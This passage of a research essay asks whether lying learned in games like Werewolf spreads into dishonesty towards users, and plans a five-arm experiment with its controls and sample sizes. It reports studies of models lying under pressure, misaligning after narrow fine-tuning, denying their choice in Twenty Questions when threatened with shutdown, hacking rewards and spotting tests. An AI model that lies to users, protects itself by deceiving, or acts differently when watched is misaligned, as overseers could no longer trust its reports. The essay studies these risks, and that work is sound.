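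Other findings fit the character account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to features inside the model that represent personas. They also observed it after reinforcement learning, the method used to train several of the Werewolf agents. In experiments by Betley and colleagues on base models trained on insecure code, 58.2% of answers were misaligned when the chat format labelled the model as an assistant, but only 5.6% when it labelled the model as a second user, so the misalignment seems to attach mostly to the assistant character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that general misbehaviour fitted the training data better, and that they had to add a special penalty to make a model misbehave in the narrow setting alone.

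On the second account, the model learns a rule tied to the context, such as "lie when the instructions make you a werewolf". The best evidence comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes in which every fish recipe contained poison and every other recipe was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It responded normally to a person bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a person bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Werewolf training has a similar structure when one model plays every role, with the werewolf's lies in place of the poisonous recipes.

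The model in that experiment followed a broader rule than "poison the fish", since its bad answers weren't limited to recipes. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas", so that a cue in the prompt brings out a different character. This combines the two accounts. A werewolf-trained model might be honest with most users but become generally deceitful when something in the prompt resembles the game.

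Experiments with reinforcement learning have had mixed results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat for reward in particular contexts and sometimes found new cheats in others, but did not become broadly misaligned. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned strategies for exploiting loopholes in four games, and these strategies were not always narrow.

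The table shows what the two accounts predict for a model trained to play the werewolf. The middle column assumes the model has taken its lies as evidence of a deceitful character.

| Situation after training | Its character changed | It learned a rule for the context |
|---|---|---|
| It reports on its own work to a user | More lies | No change |
| It plays the Seer in Werewolf | More lies, even where the truth would help | No change |
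| It bargains for a client and has secrets to keep | More lies | Perhaps more lies, because the task resembles the game |
| A user interrupts a game to ask it a sincere question | More lies | Perhaps more lies, because its instructions still call it a werewolf |

### Telling the model that the behaviour is allowed

A training method called inoculation prompting provides evidence for the second account. Researchers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove it when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) first tested this on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the training data, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

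It also worked on insecure code. When an instruction in the training examples described GPT-4.1 as a malicious, evil assistant, the model still learned to write insecure code but misbehaved far less elsewhere. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect, so the instruction's meaning matters. Tan and colleagues think that training changes the model as a whole less when the instruction already explains the behaviour. They found that the legitimate-purpose control works in much the same way.

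This is encouraging for hidden-role games, because the werewolf's role description is already an inoculation prompt. Whenever the model learns to lie as a werewolf, it is following instructions that make lying the way to win. The character account can also explain the result, since doing something on request reveals little about a model's character. But a model that behaves badly only when given the instruction has clearly learned to respond to context.

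The method has limits. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil" instruction, harmless instructions, including one that described the model as truth-seeking, could still bring out misaligned answers. Another of their tests comes unusually close to sanctioned lying. An instruction told the model to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to treat everything else truthfully and helpfully. After training on confident wrong answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to non-trivia questions when that instruction was present, even though it required honest help there. This happened about 22% of the time when another model had written the training answers and about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The lower figure is the better guide to Werewolf agents that learn from their own games. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned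 replies when the instruction was replaced with a similar or opposite one.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that fictional and role-play data can still make a model misaligned, so a fictional setting does not guarantee that behaviour stays inside it.

Hidden-role training also produces some deception that no instruction explains. A crewmate's or villager's role doesn't require inventing evidence, but the rewards described earlier can reinforce it when it exposes the right player. On the character account, these lies should spread more readily than a werewolf's, because an honest player wouldn't need to tell them. Training a model only as a crewmate or villager may therefore be riskier for its honesty than it sounds.

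## How to test whether game deception spreads

The experiment needs several copies of one model that differ only in their training. Ahn and colleagues compared honesty scores with impostor win rates across different models, but such models also differ in many other ways. An open chatbot with 7 to 14 billion parameters would be a good starting point because it is small enough to train many times and has already had some honesty training, which training on the games could undo.

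### Five arms

The groups that an experiment compares are called arms. This one would have five:

| Arm | What happens to the starting model |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Nothing |
| Deceptive | It trains only as a werewolf |
| Honest | It trains only as a villager, Seer or Doctor |
| Matched game | It trains on a game with the same number of players, speeches and votes, but no secret roles |
| Prompted | Its weights stay the same, but it reads a werewolf's instructions and a record of a game before each test |

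In the matched game, two players could openly compete with the others for votes on which bridge a town should build. Everyone would read the same fact sheet, so a false claim would be easy to spot and would rarely help a player win.

Zhang and colleagues got little improvement in most roles when they rewarded only wins, so the deceptive arm should instead earn its reward for moving votes away from a werewolf, as their Minion did. The honest arm can earn the same kind of reward for moving votes towards a werewolf, and the matched-game arm for winning votes for its bridge. The honest arm also needs a penalty for inventing evidence, since the crewmates in Among Us learned to do that. All three arms should train for the same length of time against fixed opponents.

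Before running any honesty tests, the researcher should check that the deceptive arm fools unfamiliar villagers more often than the starting model does. If it doesn't, the experiment can't show whether deception spreads.

If the deceptive arm then lies more than the starting model, there could be several reasons. Any fine-tuning can damage a model, and training it to win can make it more competitive. The matched-game arm has also been fine-tuned and trained to win, so if the deceptive arm lies more than that arm too, neither effect is enough to explain the difference. Comparing the deceptive arm with the honest arm rules out mere practice at hidden-role games. The prompted arm shows how much lying comes from having a game in the conversation. For that comparison, the deceptive arm should read the same game record before the test.

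Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and the matched-game arm controls for that general effect. But a model trained to play a werewolf also practises choosing victims, which could weaken its refusals further. The researcher should therefore test how often each arm refuses harmful requests. An extra copy with its refusals removed, but no game training, would show how much lying the loss of refusals causes by itself.

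### Saying that it is a game

The deceptive arm should come in three versions. In the first, the training instructions say that this is a game and that all the players have agreed that they might be lied to. The second has the same rules but never mentions a game, and describes the players as members of a company committee, two of whom secretly work for a rival. The third is the committee version with an added neutral sentence about how to format replies.

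The neutral sentence controls for repetition. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) attributes part of the effect of inoculation prompting to the presence of any fixed prompt during training. Without this control, a researcher might attribute an effect to permission to lie when any repeated sentence would have produced it.

If each version plays its own games, the versions will also learn from different lies. To isolate the effect of the instructions' wording, the researcher can record one set of games and fine-tune fresh copies of the model on the same speeches under each set of instructions. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the context of the training examples strongly affected which habits a model carried over to new situations, even when the examples stayed the same. But copying recorded speeches differs from learning from rewards, so it would be worth running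 the experiment both ways.

Every version then needs tests with and without game wording. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when the instructions asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the code training. A model trained on Werewolf could likewise look honest until a prompt resembles the game. If training has changed the model's character, it should lie more with or without game wording, but if it has learned to lie only in the game's context, the increase should appear mainly with game wording.

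### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states when it has no reason to lie. It has 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 of them public, each built around a fact that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). In an invented example of a pressure prompt, a politician has promised that the rate was below 5% and wants a press statement confirming it.

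In the benchmark, the model also answers the question three times with a neutral prompt. For yes-or-no questions, it answers two more indirect questions, which test whether its belief is consistent. A judge model reduces each reply to a position, such as "above 5%", and software compares the positions. The model has lied if it holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. If it repeats a false belief under pressure, it is inaccurate but honest. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers from a model with no consistent belief.

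Among ten models that Ren and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of scenarios (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63.0%).

Those scoring rules could hide an effect of game training. A model would appear to lie less if training made it more evasive, or if training damaged its knowledge and made its beliefs less consistent. The researcher should therefore report evasions and missing beliefs for each arm, as well as the share of lies among the remaining answers.

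Steering experiments by Herbster and colleagues showed that MASK can detect a change in honesty. The game-deception experiment should also include a model known to have become less honest, such as one fine-tuned on incorrect maths answers. If the tests miss that change, finding no change in the deceptive arm is only weak evidence that game deception doesn't spread.

Many of MASK's pressure prompts request the false statement, so a higher lie rate could mean that the model has become more obedient. KnownLieBench, the customer-service benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, separates obedience from willingness to lie. It first checks that the model knows a customer is owed something, such as a refund. In one condition, the model then learns only that the company would rather keep the money. In another, it is instructed to deny the refund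 and invent a reason. With customers who were slow to trust it, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases when it had only the incentive and 88% when it was instructed to lie. If game training raises only the first figure, the model has become more willing to lie without being instructed to.

### Copying the conversation

MASK has to infer what a model believes. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) instead let the model choose the hidden fact. They use a version of Twenty Questions in which the model picks an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and must keep to its choice. After a few questions that fit every object on the list, software makes one copy of the whole conversation for each object and, in each copy, asks the model whether it picked that object.

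This method is called parallel-world probing, and the copies are the "parallel worlds." An honest model answers yes in exactly one of them. A model that answers no in all of them has either denied its own choice or switched objects to avoid admitting it. Unlike a werewolf's lies, this breaks the rules. Under the instructions, the model must keep its object fixed, and denying every object makes the game invalid.

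The table shows how often each model denied every object.

| Model | No threat | Told that a "yes" loses the game | Told that losing means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

If the starting model also scored 0% without a threat, even a small rise after werewolf training would stand out. It would show that the model had begun to lie in games that forbid it, though not that it lies to users. The shutdown figures are harder to interpret because it is unclear from the published wording of that threat what counts as losing.

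### Letting the model choose its side

Players can't choose their roles in Werewolf, but in *LieCraft*, a hidden-role game designed by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), each of five players secretly decides before every mission whether to be a Cooperator or a Defector. Cooperators earn points for helping the mission and for identifying a Defector. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotaging the mission if the Cooperators don't agree on accusing a Defector. Olson and colleagues tuned the points so that either choice could be worthwhile. The game has ten versions with the same rules but different stories, including a fantasy quest, a hospital that must decide whom to treat first, and an insurer handling claims.

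How often a model chooses to defect measures its propensity, and how often its sabotage succeeds measures its ability. The two measures can rank models differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected 5% of the time but was the most successful Defector, while Gemini 2.5 Flash defected 80% of the time and deceived less effectively.

This measure of ability covers only the missions in which a model chose to defect, which may be the easier ones. To correct for that, a researcher could assign the defector role in some extra games. Defecting is also allowed and earns points, so a model that defects more after training may only have learned to pursue points more. If so, models in the matched-game arm should defect more too.

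The story also has a large effect on how often models cooperate. Qwen2.5 cooperated 78% of the time on average but only 12% in the fantasy quest, while Gemma 3 12B cooperated 92% of the time in the quest and 31% in a story about finance. The models in every arm should therefore play all ten stories.

LieCraft also provides evidence that the extra copy without refusals is worth training. When Olson and colleagues removed refusals from several open models, the Gemma and DeepSeek versions defected much more often, although the altered models were worse at carrying out their plans. Casey and colleagues' Four Bridges game could serve as a further test because it gives no player a deceptive role.

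### Conversations with ordinary users

The most direct test of honesty towards users has no game, assigned role or stated reward. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable method from OpenAI, in which researchers take a real conversation up to a user message, have a new model write the next reply, and check that reply for misbehaviour.

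Outsiders can do the same with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and older versions of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat predicted rates of misbehaviour less accurately than recent private conversations did. Its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private conversations. This inaccuracy matters less when comparing arms, since every arm would answer the same messages. The researcher should first remove conversations that mention games, secret roles or fiction.

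Deciding which replies are lies is harder. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, ignores intent because a transcript doesn't reveal it. Its rubric counts a claim as deceptive if it conflicts with the facts available to the judge or goes beyond what they support. A model would fail for claiming to have read a file it never opened, but also for making an honest mistake, so an arm with more mistakes would look more deceptive. For each suspicious reply, the researcher should therefore ask the same model about the fact in a new, neutral conversation, as MASK does.

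### How many cases and training runs

Suppose the matched-game arm lies in 20% of cases, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 25% in the deceptive arm. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the two rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent cases needed in each arm is about

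$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 20% and 25%, $n$ is about 1,090. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 cases per arm.

MASK has 1,000 public scenarios, just short of the first figure. KnownLieBench has only 64 cases in which the customer is owed something, so one pass through them could reliably detect a rise from 20% only if the rate reached about 42%. Asking the same question several times doesn't make up for the small number of cases, because the answers aren't independent. Lies in ordinary conversations are probably much rarer. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 conversations per arm, which WildChat can supply.

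The number of cases needed to detect a change also depends on the model's starting lie rate. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives MASK honesty scores of about 45% for most of the models it compares and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Detecting a five-point rise from a lie rate of 50% takes about 1,560 cases.

Testing on more cases can't make up for having only one trained model per arm. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the games, which depend on a number called the seed. Two models trained the same way with different seeds may lie at different rates, and the random choices made in training a model can affect all of its answers.

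Suppose the lie rates of models trained in the same way have a standard deviation of three percentage points. With one model per arm, the difference between two arms would have a standard error of at least 4.2 points, even with unlimited questions, so the experiment could easily miss a real rise of five points. With 1,000 questions per model, it would need about eight models per arm to have 80% power to detect that rise. A pilot study would have to estimate the real standard deviation. Dubiński and colleagues used three seeds for most of their mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations, and six for some.

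### What "no spread" would mean

If a model tells no lies in 300 independent trials, its true lie rate may still be close to 1%. If a model lies at a rate of $p$, the probability that it tells none in 300 trials is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1%.

GPT-4o's 0% lying rate in *Lying to Win* is weaker evidence than 300 games per condition would suggest. Those games were reorderings of only ten lists of objects, and 120 of them used the same five planets. The researchers also set the model to choose its most likely output each time, which removes most of the random variation. If only the ten lists count as independent cases, zero lies are compatible with a true lying rate of up to about 26%.

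Failing to find a difference between arms doesn't show that there is none, so the researcher needs to decide before the experiment how large a rise in deception would matter. With a threshold of three percentage points, the result would support "no spread" only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise lay below three points.

With eight models per arm and the assumptions above, a measured rise of one point would have an interval from about −2.5 to 4.5. That interval extends beyond a three-point bound but stays within a five-point bound, so a researcher who chose the bound after seeing the result could reach either conclusion. If the true difference were zero, a study would need about 2,790 cases per arm to have an 80% chance of passing the three-point bound, before allowing for differences between seeds.

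Williams and colleagues set a limit of this kind before examining how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 behaved in real use. They predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations.

The researcher should also name one main comparison in advance, such as the deceptive arm against the matched-game arm on MASK. With many arms and tests, at least one comparison is likely to look significant by chance.

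### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if the situation looks like a test. This would affect every arm of the experiment, but perhaps not equally, because a model trained as a werewolf has practised appearing honest to players who are looking for liars.

When Williams and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of conversations and tasks, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used probes to distinguish MASK prompts from WildChat conversations by the activations of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. But the models' replies gave no sign of awareness at least 93.9% of the time. The probes may partly have detected differences in subject or style, so this isn't proof that the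 models knew they were being tested.

If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked afterwards and mentioned a test unprompted 11.0% of the time. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.5% and 2.3%. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues report these results in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). They also trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test. Neither probes nor two other ways of reading the model's activations could reliably predict the symbol.

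In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), Baek, Li and colleagues found that models judged 15% to 55% of conversations to be tests even when told they were talking to real users. They suggest that models may sometimes misbehave because they expect researchers to find misbehaviour interesting, so recognising a test could either raise or lower the lie rate.

The researcher should ask the model in each arm, in a separate conversation, whether the scenarios look like tests. If the model in the deceptive arm labels more of them as tests, the researcher should give more weight to the ordinary conversations than to MASK.

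### Judges that mistake role-play for lying

Ren and colleagues tried to avoid obvious fiction, but some MASK scenarios still give the model a character to play. A model trained on Werewolf might stay in character more readily, and a judge could count what it says in character as lies. On 150 examples, MASK's automated labels agreed with manual ones 86.4% of the time.

Judging errors make a difference between arms harder to detect, even when they affect all arms equally. If a judge misses 14% of lies and wrongly flags 14% of honest answers, true lying rates of 20% and 25% appear as 28.4% and 32%. The apparent rise is 3.6 points instead of 5, and detecting it takes about 2,550 cases per arm instead of 1,090.

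If the judge mislabels answers more often in one arm than another, the arms could appear to differ when they don't. People who don't know which arm an answer came from should therefore check a sample from each. The researcher can also take the model out of character and ask whether its earlier answer was true. When Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its reports agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. The judge should also see the model's private reasoning in every arm or in none, because *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found lower honesty scores when the judge saw only the final answer.

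### Games that the model already knows

Olson and colleagues point out that strategy guides for familiar games are widely available online, so a model may have learned how to play from them before any game training. The models in every arm start with this knowledge, so it can't explain a difference between arms by itself. But a model that recognises Werewolf has also learned that lying is normal in that game, which may help confine its lying to the game. Deception learned in an unfamiliar game might therefore spread further.

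To check, the researcher could repeat the deceptive and honest arms with a newly invented game whose roles have neutral names such as A and B. MASK has a similar problem because its public scenarios have been online since 2025 and may be in a recent model's training data. New scenarios written in the same way would be safer.

### Possible results

In this table, "lies more" means more than the matched-game arm, unless a row names another comparison.

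| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The deceptive arm doesn't fool new villagers better than the starting model | Nothing about spread, because the training didn't work |
| All three trained arms lie more than the starting model, by similar amounts | Fine-tuning or competition made the model less honest, and deceptive roles added nothing detectable |
| The deceptive and honest arms both lie more, by similar amounts | Hidden-role games reduce honesty whichever side the model plays |
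| Only the deceptive arm lies more, including to ordinary users | Deception learned in the game has spread to users |
| Only the deceptive arm lies more, and only when the test has game wording | The model learned a rule for the context, which could still cause lies in tasks that resemble the game |
| The deceptive arm lies more only if its training instructions didn't mention a game | Saying that it is a game helps to contain the deception |
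| The deceptive arm lies more, but no more than the copy without refusals, and it refuses fewer harmful requests | Loss of refusals may explain the lies |
| The deceptive arm's lies succeed more often when it is told to lie, but it doesn't lie more by choice | Ability has spread, but there is no sign that propensity has |
| The deceptive arm doesn't lie more, and the confidence interval stays below the bound | Any spread is smaller than the bound for this model, game and training method, provided the tests detected the model known to be less honest |
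| The deceptive arm doesn't clearly lie more, but the confidence interval extends above the bound | The experiment was too small to decide |
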